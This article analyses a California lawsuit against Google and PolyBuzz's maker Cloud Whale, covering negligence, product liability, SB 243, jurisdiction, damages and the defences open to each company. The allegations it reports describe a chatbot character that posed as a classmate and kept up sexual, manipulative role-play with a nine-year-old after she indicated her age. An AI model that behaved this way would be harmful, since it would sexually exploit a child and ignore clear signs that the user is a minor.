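# The lawsuit against Google and the maker of PolyBuzz over a nine-year-old's use of a sexual chatbot

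## The lawsuit, the parties and what is alleged

Nadeze Connelly, a mother from the San Francisco Bay Area, sued Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, the maker of the chatbot app PolyBuzz, in Los Angeles County Superior Court in the week of 4 December 2026. According to *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured* (Barmann, 2026), she alleges that a YouTube advertisement lured her nine-year-old daughter to PolyBuzz, that the girl could download the app although Google's app store marks it for users aged 17 and over, and that a character in the app then drew the girl into sexual role-play. Neither company had commented publicly by 4 December, so the only account of what happened to the child comes from Connelly's side.

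PolyBuzz is a companion chatbot, a conversational AI program built to act as a friend, partner or fictional character over many conversations. People use companion chatbots to talk to the character, whereas they mostly use general assistants such as ChatGPT to get something done. A general assistant can also play a character if someone asks it to.

### Who is suing whom, and for what

Connelly filed the suit on her daughter's behalf, according to Focal News' *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026). A child cannot conduct a lawsuit alone in California, so an adult, usually a parent, does it under the court's supervision, and any money won for the child's injuries belongs to the child. The family's law firm is Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy. *Google, PolyBuzz sued over alleged abuse of nine-year-old girl* (Bradley, 2026) places it in Burlingame, just south of San Francisco.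 The firm had previously brought a suit against social media companies. In its announcement of that suit, *The San Mateo County Board of Education and the San Mateo Superintendent*, its lawyer Karin Swope accused the companies of designing their platforms to be addictive and of delivering harmful content to young people.

The case involves Google as the owner of YouTube, where the girl allegedly saw the advertisement, and as the operator of Google Play, where she allegedly got the app. In the published accounts, Connelly does not accuse Google of building the chatbot or writing its messages. Barmann calls this defendant "Google/Alphabet", which leaves it unclear whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a separate defendant.

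Connelly accuses both companies of negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. She also brings claims for product liability and under SB 243, California's companion chatbot law. Product liability makes those who make or distribute a product responsible for harm caused by its defects or missing warnings. Barmann reports that the negligence claim is against both companies but does not make clear whether the other two are. Connelly wants damages for her daughter's emotional distress. No report gives a sum, which is expected at this stage because California does not allow plaintiffs to state one in a personal injury complaint.

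Connelly said in a written statement that the chat logs had horrified her, and that she had sued to protect her child and give other parents hope. Her lawyer, Zachary Zaharoff, accused Cloud Whale of failing to take even basic precautions and said that Google had aimed the advertisement at the girl "knowing she was a minor". He also told reporters that companies could do more for children but hold back because it would cost them revenue. These are an advocate's claims at the start of a case, and the one about what Google knew will need the most proof.

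A lawsuit like this starts with a complaint, the document in which the plaintiff sets out her allegations and the legal claims based on them. The lawyer who signs it vouches that the facts have evidence behind them or probably will once the two sides have exchanged documents, but nobody has cross-examined a witness at that stage. The news reports don't independently confirm the allegations, because they all seem to rely on the complaint, the mother and her lawyer. Barmann takes important details from two television stations, KRON4 and NBC Bay Area, and Focal News carries the same words from Connelly that Barmann credits to the NBC interview.

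### The alleged events and the records that could prove them

If Connelly's allegations are true, the two companies' computers recorded most of what happened, so this case depends less on memory than many disputes over injury to a child. The public has seen only a few phrases from the chats, quoted by journalists, and the app's age rating, which is listed on Google Play. The account data, advertisement logs, download records and therapy notes are still private.

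The sequence begins with the girl's YouTube account, which Barmann describes as "associated with a child under 13". Google's account data would show whether that is right, but the phrase could mean different things. Someone may have entered the girl's true birth date, or a parent may have set up a supervised account, a Google account for a child that a parent manages and that records the child's age. Or Google may only have estimated her age from what she watched. A recorded birth date or a supervised account would support Zaharoff's claim about what Google knew much better than an estimate would.

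Connelly alleges that the girl saw a targeted advertisement for PolyBuzz while using YouTube. "Targeted" can mean that the advertiser asked for a particular audience, or that software matched the advertisement to the video on the screen regardless of who was watching. Only Google's advertising logs can show which happened here. They should also show which advertisement ran, when, and on which account. Whoever bought the advertisement would have the campaign settings.

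Google Play records which account installed an app and on which device. This record may matter more than the news coverage suggests, because nobody has reported whether the girl used the same account in the store as on YouTube. Children often use a parent's phone or tablet. If an adult's account was active in the store, Google could argue that nothing there indicated a child was downloading the app. If the girl's own account was active and included her age, Google would have to explain why it let a nine-year-old install an app for users 17 and over.

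The published accounts are hardest to reconcile on whether any age warning appeared. Barmann writes that the girl could download and use the app without any age-restriction messaging, and Focal News reports Zaharoff as saying that neither PolyBuzz nor Google Play showed her an age check, a warning or a disclaimer. Yet Barmann also reports that the store marked the app 17-and-over, and cites a review by Bright Canary, a parenting and technology website, which found that PolyBuzz's mobile app had a weak age check and its website had none. These statements can all be true, because a store page can carry an age label without showing a prompt that stops a child, and an app's sign-up screens can change from one month to the next. But a jury might treat an allegation that there was no warning differently from an allegation that the warning was easy to miss or get past. The app version on the girl's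 device, the store page as it stood that day and the sign-up data on Cloud Whale's servers could settle the matter.

Focal News reports that the girl created a PolyBuzz account. Connelly alleges that the girl indicated early in the conversations that she was under 13, and that the chatbot carried on. The chat logs are the obvious evidence for this. Connelly has seen logs, and her lawyers cite them in the complaint, but the press has not published the girl's exact words about her age. The wording and timing matter because a plain statement of age in the opening messages would be stronger evidence than a passing remark about school. Even a plain statement might not prove that Cloud Whale knew her age, since a message can be logged without any employee reading it or any filter flagging it.

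According to the allegations Barmann reports, the character posed as a classmate and described sexual acts with her. Focal News writes of "days" of role-play and calls it violent and manipulative as well as sexual. Barmann does not mention violence, and neither report says how many days or hours the role-play lasted. Complete logs would be needed to establish its content and length, because each side can choose extracts that suit it.

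Connelly says her daughter had been playing with dolls and was a little different after using the chatbot: "Something changed, something broke inside of her." She alleges that the change made ongoing therapy necessary. Connelly can testify to what she saw, and teachers or relatives may be able to support her account. The therapist's notes and bills would show when treatment began and what it was for. Therapy notes are normally confidential, but a plaintiff who claims damages for emotional distress puts her mental state in dispute, so the companies can ask for the relevant parts. A judge can keep those parts out of public view. Even with complete notes, the two sides may still disagree about what caused the change.

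Neither Barmann nor Focal News says when any of the alleged events took place. Both describe California's chatbot law, SB 243, as enacted this year, but the governor signed it on 13 October 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. If the conversations took place before then, the SB 243 claim would be hard to sustain, though the negligence and product liability claims would not depend on that law.

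### Why the case will probably stay in state court

Companies sued in state court often try to move the case to federal court, a step called removal. One reason is that a federal civil jury must normally be unanimous, whereas a California state jury needs only nine of its twelve jurors to agree on a verdict.

Federal courts can take only certain kinds of case. One kind is a dispute over more than $75,000 between citizens of different states, in which no plaintiff shares a state with any defendant. Google is a citizen of California because its headquarters are in Mountain View, and Connelly and her daughter presumably are too. Where Cloud Whale is based makes no difference, because one shared state is enough to keep the case out of federal court on this ground.

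Federal courts also hear claims that arise under federal law, but the reported claims all rest on California law. Google may well raise a defence under Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of content supplied by others. A federal defence does not by itself give a federal court jurisdiction.

A recent suit against Google went the other way. The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reported in November that the parents of a 13-year-old girl had sued the company in a California court over its AI on a school-issued computer. The case was then removed to federal court, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Those parents live in North Carolina, so they share no state with Google. (Another rule normally stops a company from removing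 such a case from the courts of its own home state, but the wording covers only defendants who have already received the papers, and some companies move fast for that reason.)

If Connelly settled with Google within the first year and continued against Cloud Whale alone, Cloud Whale could still try to move the rest of the case to federal court, provided it turned out not to be Californian. Google could also ask the state court to move the case to another county. None of the reports explains why a Bay Area family with a Bay Area law firm filed in Los Angeles.

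### From filing to trial

Connelly's lawyers must first serve the two companies by formally delivering the complaint and a summons. California's court rules give the lawyers 60 days from filing to do this. Once served, each company has 30 days to respond, often with an extension. Serving Google is routine, but serving Cloud Whale could take much longer if it has no office or agent in the United States, because delivery abroad usually goes through treaty channels. Focal News reports that PolyBuzz's developer did not answer a request for comment. Its silence means little this early, since companies rarely discuss a new lawsuit and neither had yet had to answer in court.

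The likely first response is a demurrer, a defendant's request that a California court dismiss claims that would fail even if the alleged facts were true. Because the judge assumes those facts are true, the judge could decide at this stage whether Section 230 protects Google from claims like these, but not whether the girl really gave her age. A plaintiff who loses on a demurrer usually gets a chance to rewrite the complaint.

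If any claim survives, each side can demand documents from the other, put written questions and examine witnesses under oath. The account data, advertisement logs and full chat logs should become available at this stage, at least to the lawyers. Once the companies know of the suit, they must preserve relevant records, even those they would ordinarily delete. After this exchange of evidence, they can ask the judge to rule for them without a trial, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. At trial, Connelly would have to show that her version is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal case.

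The girl's age could bring the case to trial sooner. California law lets a plaintiff under 14 in a personal injury case ask for priority, and a judge who grants it must schedule the trial to start within 120 days. Her lawyers may prefer to wait before asking, because a short timetable would give them less time to get records from the two companies.

The same Los Angeles court has already tried one case about a child's use of YouTube. A 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child, and the jury found against YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Fortune (2026) reported in July that both companies had appealed. Engadget's *YouTube settles early test case over social media harm to children* puts the award at $6 million, of which Google's share was $1.8 million, and reports that YouTube settled another of the early cases. Engadget counted more than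 3,300 such suits pending in California's state courts. They are an imperfect guide to Connelly's prospects, because those plaintiffs object to the design of the platforms, while her complaint about Google concerns an advertisement and a download that led to another company's product. The suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are a closer comparison for the chatbot side of her case. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that those suits are now before a San Francisco court.

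Most civil cases settle before a jury hears them, and this one may too. Because the plaintiff is a child, a judge would have to approve the terms of any settlement between Connelly and the companies.

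## The mother's legal case against both companies

A plaintiff who claims negligence in California must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Connelly can apply these elements separately to the advertisement, the download and the conversation. A jury might find Google careless about one but not another, and only Cloud Whale ran the chatbot.

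### Negligence in the advertisement, the download and the conversation

California law generally requires people and companies to take ordinary care not to injure others through their actions. Judges are much less likely to find a duty when a company only failed to protect someone from a danger that another party created. The plaintiff then usually has to show a special relationship, such as the one between a school and its pupils. Connelly's lawyers will therefore want to present Google's role as something it did rather than a failure to protect.

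The advertisement fits that description well because, according to Connelly, Google's own systems showed it to the girl. Her lawyers could cite a 1975 case about a Los Angeles radio station that offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car onto the central divider, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, reasoning that its broadcasts had created the danger and that it could have foreseen how young listeners would react. An advertiser can similarly foresee that a child who sees an advertisement for an app may install it, since that is the response the advertiser wants.

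To prove breach, Connelly would argue that a careful company compares the age on an account with the app's age rating before showing the advertisement. If Google had recorded the girl's age, it already had both facts and could have compared them with little effort. Causation requires that the advertisement was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which normally means that the harm would not have happened without it. If the girl installed the app within minutes of tapping the advertisement, that would be strong evidence. Google could answer that the chatbot did the harm, but a foreseeable later event does not excuse an earlier careless act. Barmann describes PolyBuzz's characters as designed to start flirtatious and sexualised conversations. If Google knew that, or should have known it, it could have foreseen that a child using the app would encounter such conversations.

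For the download, Connelly can again point to an act by Google, because Google Play delivered the app to the device. Her relationship with Google may also support her claim. A company that takes on a task to protect someone must do it with reasonable care, at least where people rely on it. That rule would fit her case well if she had set up a supervised account and trusted it to keep adult apps away from her daughter. The 17-and-over label would then help her prove breach, because Google would struggle to argue that it thought the app suitable for a nine-year-old.

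Cloud Whale's duty is easier to establish because its own software was exchanging messages with the girl. Connelly alleges that the company let her in without an effective age check and that the chatbot carried on after she had indicated she was under 13. The second allegation is stronger because it does not depend on what a sign-up screen looked like on a particular day. PolyBuzz has a "Pure Mode" which, Barmann reports, stops characters from holding age-inappropriate conversations. A jury could reasonably ask why a child's statement of her age did not switch it on. California courts also presume negligence when a defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred, so a breach of SB 243 could support this claim too.

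Both companies could argue that something else caused the girl's distress. Meta tried this unsuccessfully in the Los Angeles social media trial. According to a podcast by the law firm Barclay Damon, Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt attributed the plaintiff's mental health problems to other causes, including a learning disability and a difficult home life. But a substantial factor need not be the only cause. Connelly also has to prove a shorter sequence of events, days of conversation followed by a change she noticed, while the Los Angeles plaintiff had to account for years of use.

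### Defects in the app's design and warnings

Strict product liability, unlike negligence, depends on the product rather than the company's conduct, so a plaintiff can win without proving that anyone was careless. Trellis' *Strict Products Liability*, a guide to California case law, explains that a plaintiff may sue for strict liability or negligence. Connelly's strict liability claim can succeed only if the app or the chatbot's words count as a product, which courts have not settled.

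A product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a bad weld, and nothing reported so far suggests that PolyBuzz failed to work as Cloud Whale intended. Connelly has better arguments about the chatbot's design and warnings.

California has two tests for a defective design, and a plaintiff needs to satisfy only one. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The test is for cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. In *Arena v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1998), the California Court of Appeal applied it to raw asbestos. Connelly would say that any parent expects an app to stop sexual role-play once a user indicates that she is a child. Cloud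 Whale could reply that people who choose a 17-and-over role-play app expect sexual content. But the test also covers foreseeable use, and it is hard to call a child's use unforeseeable if the maker advertised on YouTube and built a mode for teenagers.

The risk-benefit test may suit her even better. She would have to show that the design caused the harm, and Cloud Whale would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost. Her chances depend largely on which design choice she attacks. Cloud Whale could defend romantic role-play in general by pointing to the adults who enjoy it, but it would struggle to name a benefit of continuing sexual role-play with a user who has indicated that she is under 13. Pure Mode suggests that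 a safer design was feasible, though Cloud Whale could say that switching users to it automatically would sometimes lock out adults, since users cannot turn it off.

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that strict liability for a missing warning covers only risks that the maker knew of or could have known of from the best scientific knowledge of the time. Connelly should meet this requirement easily, as the 17-and-over label shows that someone had recognised a risk to children.

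The 17-and-over label makes another part of the claim harder, because Cloud Whale can call it a warning. Connelly would answer that parents can't learn from an age on a store page that the characters start sexual conversations, and that a nine-year-old can't be expected to act on it. She would also have to show that a better warning would have changed the outcome, probably one that reached her before the app was installed. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025* (2025) describes three earlier suits over the chatbot service Character.AI in which families made a simpler complaint about the store. They alleged that Google Play's rating misled parents into thinking the service was safe for children as young as 13. Connelly can't make that complaint, because the label in her case was 17 and over.

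### Whether Google Play belongs to the chain of distribution

Google did not design PolyBuzz, so the strict liability claim against it can succeed only if Google is part of the app's chain of distribution, meaning the businesses that pass a product from its maker to the consumer. The leading case on online marketplaces is the California Court of Appeal's *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020). Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from a seller called E-Life. She alleged that it exploded months later and burned her severely. Amazon argued that it ran a marketplace and had not sold her anything, and the trial judge agreed. The Court of Appeal reversed and held that Amazon could be strictly liable.

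Amazon had stored the battery, taken Bolger's money, shipped the battery in its own packaging and kept about 40 percent of the price. But the court did not require a sale or physical possession for liability. It relied on two cases from the 1960s, one about a middleman who never held the defective fuse he supplied, the other about a tyre dealer who handed over tyres that another company had sold. It then considered whether holding Amazon liable would serve the doctrine's purposes, which are to compensate injured people, encourage safer products and let the businesses involved share the cost.

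Connelly's lawyers can use this reasoning. Google Play delivers the app, sets terms for developers and can remove an app that breaks them, so Google can press developers to make their apps safer. Connelly may also have trouble getting compensation from the app's maker. In Bolger's case, two defendants never appeared in court, and serving a third in China would have taken two to three years. Cloud Whale may be as hard to reach, and even a chatbot maker within reach may have no money. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reported in October that Character.AI had gone bankrupt after serious revenue problems and several lawsuits over the deaths of minors.

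A second appeal court followed Bolger in 2021 in a case about a hoverboard. Amazon had not stored or shipped the hoverboard, which makes the case slightly more like one against an app store. According to Justia's summary of the decision, *Loomis v. Amazon.com LLC*, the court also let a negligent product liability claim go ahead because Amazon had cited no authority for limiting such claims to manufacturers and sellers.

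Google could reply that PolyBuzz is free to download. Bolger paid Amazon, and the court thought that the risk of an insolvent seller should fall on a business that had benefited from the sale. Connelly could answer that Google benefits in other ways, from the advertisement that led to the download and from any commission on in-app purchases. What each company delivered may matter more than the price. Amazon shipped the battery that exploded, while Google delivered an app that was mainly a way to reach Cloud Whale's service, where the conversation took place. Amazon also kept its sellers from dealing directly with customers, as PolyBuzz does with its users.

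The judges in Bolger limited their ruling to the facts of that case and expressed no opinion on other websites that offer other companies' products. Amazon had cited the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, which excludes firms that only advertise a product. The judges replied that Amazon had done far more than advertise. The YouTube advertisement alone would therefore probably not make Google a distributor, but it strengthens the case when combined with the download. The opinion quotes a legal guide's argument that companies in the distribution chain use advertising to expose more people to a dangerous product.

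Strict liability for app stores would go further than some child-protection advocates have asked. *Briefly*, a policy paper from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, proposes that a store should share liability when it knows, or reasonably should know, that an app breaks the store's own child-protection policies. Connelly's product claim would not require her to prove such knowledge. Google would also invoke Section 230. The Bolger court rejected that defence for Amazon, but the law firm Proskauer reports that a court in a case against Apple treated approving an app for the App Store as publishing.

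### Damages for distress without a physical injury

None of the published accounts mentions a physical injury to the girl. California courts can still award damages for emotional distress in a negligence case, but the distress must be serious, meaning that a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position could not cope with it. The defendant must also have breached a duty owed to the plaintiff herself. The California Supreme Court held in 1993 that, with rare exceptions, the breach must also have threatened physical injury.

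That last condition is hard for Connelly to meet, because a chatbot cannot touch a child. She has two plausible answers. The condition does not apply where a defendant has taken on a duty concerning the plaintiff's emotional state, and her lawyers could argue that a company offering an artificial friend or partner has done so. They could also try to show that sexual conversations put a young child at risk of physical harm, such as self-harm, but they would need expert evidence.

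Only the daughter's distress is likely to qualify for damages. California law generally lets a relative recover for the distress of seeing someone hurt only if the relative was there and understood what was happening, but Connelly read the chat logs afterwards.

The product liability claim faces a stricter rule. The judges in Bolger repeated an earlier statement by the state's highest court that strict liability covers only "physical harm to person or property". Courts have used this rule mainly to exclude financial losses such as repair costs and lost profits, so it may not settle whether distress is covered. Even so, Connelly would be asking a judge to extend strict liability.

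A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress would not require a physical threat, but Connelly would have to prove outrageous conduct and at least reckless disregard for the girl. The family of the 13-year-old who sued Google in November made this claim, along with claims of design defect, failure to warn, negligence and fraudulent concealment, according to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). There is no report that Connelly has made an infliction claim, though she could ask to add one later.

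### How the companies would share an award

If Connelly wins against both companies, the amount Google owes could vary severalfold depending on the type of claim. California's Proposition 51, which voters passed in 1986, made each defendant responsible only for its own share of non-economic damages, which include emotional distress (*Civil Code section 1431.2*). A plaintiff can still collect all economic damages, such as medical expenses, from any one of the responsible defendants. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Rashidi v. Moser*, a medical case, that defendants pay for non-economic harm in proportion to their fault.

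Suppose a jury awards $1,000,000 for the girl's distress and $50,000 for therapy, and assigns 80 percent of the fault to Cloud Whale and 20 percent to Google. These numbers are invented. The table shows the most Google could have to pay if Cloud Whale paid nothing.

| Part of the award | Both companies liable only for negligence | Both strictly liable in one chain of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Distress, $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
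| Therapy, $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Google's maximum | $250,000 | $1,050,000 |

Under negligence alone, the girl would lose the other $800,000 if Cloud Whale could not pay. Under strict liability, Google would have to pay that money and then try to recover it from Cloud Whale.

The rule behind the last column comes from the California Court of Appeal's *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp* (1997). The fork of Shawn Wimberly's mountain bike broke and threw him to the ground. Derby, the distributor, wanted the jury to divide the fault between it and others, including the Taiwanese manufacturer that had made a bad weld. The court held that a strictly liable company cannot reduce what it owes by blaming others in the same product's chain of distribution. The judges reasoned that otherwise injured people would have to prove negligence, and defendants could shift the blame to companies that were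 insolvent or out of reach.

Google would have grounds to attack that rule. Reed Smith (1998), a law firm writing from the defence side, pointed out that the Wimberly court relied on an earlier opinion that lawyers can no longer cite as authority because it was later depublished. In Arena, the asbestos case, the California Court of Appeal applied Proposition 51 even though the plaintiffs relied only on strict liability. The two decisions are compatible if the rule depends on the number of products, since people with asbestos disease have often been exposed to several companies' products and Wimberly's injury came from one. Connelly's case also involves one product, which favours her.

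The companies might also blame Connelly for not supervising her daughter. Wimberly does not prevent a jury from counting the fault of someone outside the chain. In the invented example, a 10 percent share for the mother would take $100,000 off the distress damages that the companies owe, even if both were strictly liable. The reduction would apply even though nobody had sued her. The California Supreme Court decided in 1992 that a defendant need not cover an employer's share of non-economic damages, even though the injured worker could not sue the employer.

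### The weakest link in each claim

The negligence claim over the advertisement depends most on what Google knew about the girl's age. If Google had only estimated her age and got it wrong, its failure to block the advertisement would look much less careless. Causation may be the harder element to prove in the claim over the download. PolyBuzz also has a website, which reportedly did not ask users their age, so Google could argue that a child who wanted to use the chatbot would have reached it without Google Play. Connelly's best reply would be evidence that the girl had never heard of PolyBuzz before she saw the advertisement and followed it to the store.

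The negligence claim against Cloud Whale looks strong on duty and breach if the logs support what Connelly alleges. It is more likely to fail on damage, because the breach must have threatened physical injury. The design claim faces a stricter version of the same problem, and the warning claim has the further problem that a nine-year-old might have ignored any warning the app could have shown her.

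The strict liability claim against Google is the most ambitious. A judge would have to accept that a chatbot app is a product, that a store offering it free is part of its chain of distribution, and that strict liability covers distress without physical injury. The SB 243 claim avoids most of these problems, but it depends on when the conversations happened and on what the law required Cloud Whale to know about the girl's age.

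## How PolyBuzz works and the defence open to its maker

What Cloud Whale could have known about the girl's age depends partly on the information PolyBuzz requests from new users. The phone app and the website differ in this, and both may have changed since her conversations, so the date of each observation matters.

### An app built around users' characters

PolyBuzz was originally called Poly.AI. Its iPhone version was released in May 2023, according to the *PolyBuzz* page on AppGoblin, a site that collects data about apps. The name changed in November 2024. Exodus Privacy scanned the Android app for tracking code under the old name on 5 November (*Poly.AI*, 2024) and under the new one on 30 November (*PolyBuzz*, 2024).

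A user chooses a character and types or talks to it, and the software answers in character. Anyone can create a character and keep it private or share it with everyone, according to the App Store's *PolyBuzz* listing of May 2026. Barmann puts the number of characters at more than 10 million, in categories that include anime, horror, fantasy and several sexual themes. The marketing has stressed a lack of restrictions. Before its name changed, Poly AI promoted "free, private, and unrestricted" conversations in a press release. The *PolyBuzz* page on Product Hunt, a site where companies promote new products, advertises "unrestricted" chats with an AI boyfriend or girlfriend.

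Cloud Whale appears to check public characters more closely than private conversations. Wikipedia's *User:PolyBuzz/PolyBuzz*, a draft article by an account with the app's name, describes a strict review before a character goes public, but also promotes chats with "no sensitive word filter". Anyone can pick such an account name, but *Is PolyBuzz safe for kids?*, a guide from Qustodio, which sells parental controls, also says that PolyBuzz bans the public display of explicit material but does not screen private chats. The guide is undated but cites a 2025 report.

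The review process could matter for the character that allegedly posed as a classmate. Unless the girl created it herself, another user or Cloud Whale must have made it public, and the company should have reviewed it before release. Cloud Whale's records may show who wrote the character, what the description contained and who approved it.

Chatting on PolyBuzz is free. In May 2026 Cloud Whale sold monthly subscriptions for $9.90, $19.90 and $29.90, and packs of coins, an in-app currency, for $2.49 to $19.90. Users can also earn coins by watching advertisements or coming back regularly. Qustodio reports that subscribers can get longer memory, faster replies and no advertisements, and that the most expensive tier includes a "Passion model" designed mostly for sexual role-play.

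Exodus Privacy's scan of PolyBuzz on 30 November 2024 found code from 21 trackers, many of them advertising networks, including AdMob, Google's service for placing advertisements in other companies' apps. The presence of AdMob's code does not prove that advertisements ran through it. If they did, Google could earn money from people who used PolyBuzz without paying, which would help Connelly answer the argument that Google gained nothing from a free download.

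Barmann's figure of more than 50 million downloads on Google Play is consistent with earlier install data. AppGoblin's *PolyBuzz* page for the Android version showed 36.8 million installs in February 2026 and about 1.6 million new ones a month. At that rate, installs would reach roughly 53 million by December, though many people soon delete an app they install. AppGoblin also found two paid advertisements for the app but does not show whether either ran on YouTube.

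### Who owns Cloud Whale

App Store and trademark records do not show who owns Cloud Whale Interactive Technology LLC. A European version of the App Store's *PolyBuzz* page, from June 2026, gives an address in Wilmington, Delaware. TrademarkDir's *POLYCHAT Trademark*, a copy of a US trademark record, gives a different Wilmington address and lists 29 trademarks under the company's name. Delaware does not require limited liability companies to name their owners publicly, and many firms have a Wilmington address but no staff there. The phone number listed in the App Store has an area code from the peninsula south of San Francisco, but this is weak evidence of an office there because anyone can use such a number from elsewhere.

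If Cloud Whale is a Delaware company, as the addresses suggest, it must keep an agent in the state to receive legal papers. Connelly's lawyers could then serve it without going through a foreign government. Collecting an award could still be hard if the company has little money, because courts rarely make owners pay a company's debts. The owners' identity would also matter if Connelly settled with Google and Cloud Whale then tried to move the case to federal court. Federal courts treat a limited liability company as a citizen of every state where its owners are citizens, so one Californian owner could keep the case in state court.

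### Age questions on the phone and the website

Users can see the app's age label before installing it from a store. In June 2024 the App Store's *Poly.AI* page had a 17+ label and listed only mild or infrequent suggestive themes. By May 2026 the label was 18+ and the App Store listed frequent sexual content or nudity. Apple dropped its 17+ category in 2025, which may explain the higher age but does not explain the new content description, which Apple bases on the developer's own answers. The girl allegedly used Google Play, where the label was 17+.

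Andrea Nelson tested the next steps by creating one account for an adult and another for a 14-year-old. She describes the test in *Is Polybuzz Safe for Kids?* (2026), written for BrightCanary, which sells software for monitoring children's phones and so has a commercial interest in parents' worries. The phone app asked for a birth date but no proof, and it let users change the date once. The website did not ask for an age. Qustodio describes the same difference between the app and the website.

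For the 14-year-old's account, Nelson used the Gmail address of a supposed 10-year-old, and the sign-up apparently went through. PolyBuzz may have ignored the age Google had on file, or may never have received it. Nelson does not say whether she signed in through Google or only typed the address, which would be different tests.

Her review is dated 6 April 2026, but she writes that the app took its new name in January "of this year". The name had changed in November 2024, so she may have run the test in 2025 and updated the page later. Neither she nor Qustodio reports what happens when someone enters a birth date that makes them younger than 13, so it is unclear whether the app would have turned away a nine-year-old who gave her real age.

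Pure Mode, which the company also calls teen mode, is the app's main protection for younger users. According to Nelson's summary of the company's website, the app switches it on automatically for teenagers, who cannot switch it off, and other users can choose it. The company promises content that is "safe and appropriate" for children. But the automatic setting depends on the app having the right age, so a child who entered an adult's birth date, or who signed up on the website, would presumably start without it. Nelson does not say whether a teenager could leave the mode by using the one permitted change of birth date.

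When Nelson first opened the app's page of suggested characters with Pure Mode on, she found a scenario with suggestive imagery, a simulated school shooting and a role-play with an apparent incest theme. This is good evidence that the mode did not remove such content from the suggestions on her account, but much weaker evidence about conversations, because she published none. A more useful test would be to send the same messages to the same characters with Pure Mode on and off, and publish the replies.

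The reviewers disagree about parental controls. Nelson found none, while Qustodio describes tools that let families limit time and see usage but not conversations. Cloud Whale may have added these tools between the two reviews. *Is PolyBuzz AI Safe for Kids?*, a more recent page by Elsa, updated on 2 November 2026, also judges the app unsafe and describes parents on Reddit finding explicit role-play. It comes from AirDroid, another seller of parental controls. All three companies could be right about PolyBuzz, but a jury would probably give more weight to an expert who tested the version the girl used.

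### A product for adults

Cloud Whale has not answered the complaint publicly, so its likely defence has to be inferred from the app's labels, its reported terms and general legal principles. Its strongest argument is that PolyBuzz is a product for adults and so does not have to be safe for children. The app stores labelled it as one, a milder mode was available, and under the terms, as Qustodio reports them, use by anyone under 18 is "strictly prohibited". If the nine-year-old got into the app by giving a false birth date, Cloud Whale could say that she had misled it, and that the adults around her or the store should have stopped her. It may also argue that the constitutional right to free speech protects role-play for adults.

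This defence fits poorly with some of the company's own choices. Cloud Whale bans under-18s from PolyBuzz but built a mode for teenagers. Qustodio quotes a company guide that describes the app as "tailored for young users", and the Android listing copied by AppGoblin invites people to "start a rizz story", using young people's slang for charm. "Young users" could mean people in their twenties, but a jury might still conclude that Cloud Whale expected teenagers and wrote the ban mainly to protect itself. Connelly would then have to persuade the jury that a company expecting 14-year-olds should also have expected a nine-year-old.

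A false birth date might not help Cloud Whale much either. California juries compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, and few jurors would expect a nine-year-old to understand why an app wants to know when she was born. Even trespassers have some legal protection, because in 1968 the California Supreme Court abandoned the rule that a landowner's duty depended on whether the injured person was a guest or a trespasser. Connelly could argue by analogy that a ban in the app's terms does not free Cloud Whale from taking reasonable care towards children it could expect to use the app anyway.

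The labels, the terms and the sign-up screen all come before the first message. If the girl then indicated that she was under 13, as Connelly alleges, Cloud Whale had new information that contradicted any adult birth date on her account.

Cloud Whale's best reply may be that people say untrue things in role-play. An adult talking to a character who poses as a classmate might well pretend to be a pupil, and software cannot easily tell pretence from fact. This argument would be serious if the girl's remark was ambiguous. If she gave her age plainly, the app could at least have paused the conversation and asked whether it was true. Connelly could also argue that sexual role-play should stop whenever a user presents herself as a child, even if she might be an adult pretending. Cloud Whale could then have been careless even without knowing the girl's real age.

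If another user wrote the character, Cloud Whale might blame that user and invoke Section 230. But that user would have supplied only the character's description and settings. The service generated the replies to the girl, so they would be hard to treat as entirely someone else's content.

### Why the terms would bind a child only weakly

Cloud Whale could also try to avoid a jury trial by asking a judge to send the case to a private arbitrator. Many apps' terms require users to settle disputes this way, but it is unclear from published accounts of the lawsuit whether PolyBuzz's terms do.

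Such a clause would be weak against a nine-year-old. California's Family Code lets minors make many kinds of contract, but it generally lets them cancel, or disaffirm, a contract before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. Any words or conduct that clearly reject the contract are enough. The exceptions include contracts for necessities, but a companion chatbot is hardly a necessity. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal applied the general rule in a minor's lawsuit against the video game company Electronic Arts over virtual currency. It refused to send the dispute to arbitration because the minor had disaffirmed the user agreement.

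California courts have also let minors disaffirm contracts after lying about their age, so a false birth date would probably not make the clause enforceable. Cloud Whale would also be in the awkward position of trying to hold the girl to terms that barred her from using the app.

A better argument for Cloud Whale would be that a minor cannot keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its burdens. In 2012 a federal judge held young Facebook users to the site's choice of court for disputes, partly because they were still using the site. That reasoning would have little force here if the girl stopped using PolyBuzz after her mother read the chat logs, as seems likely.

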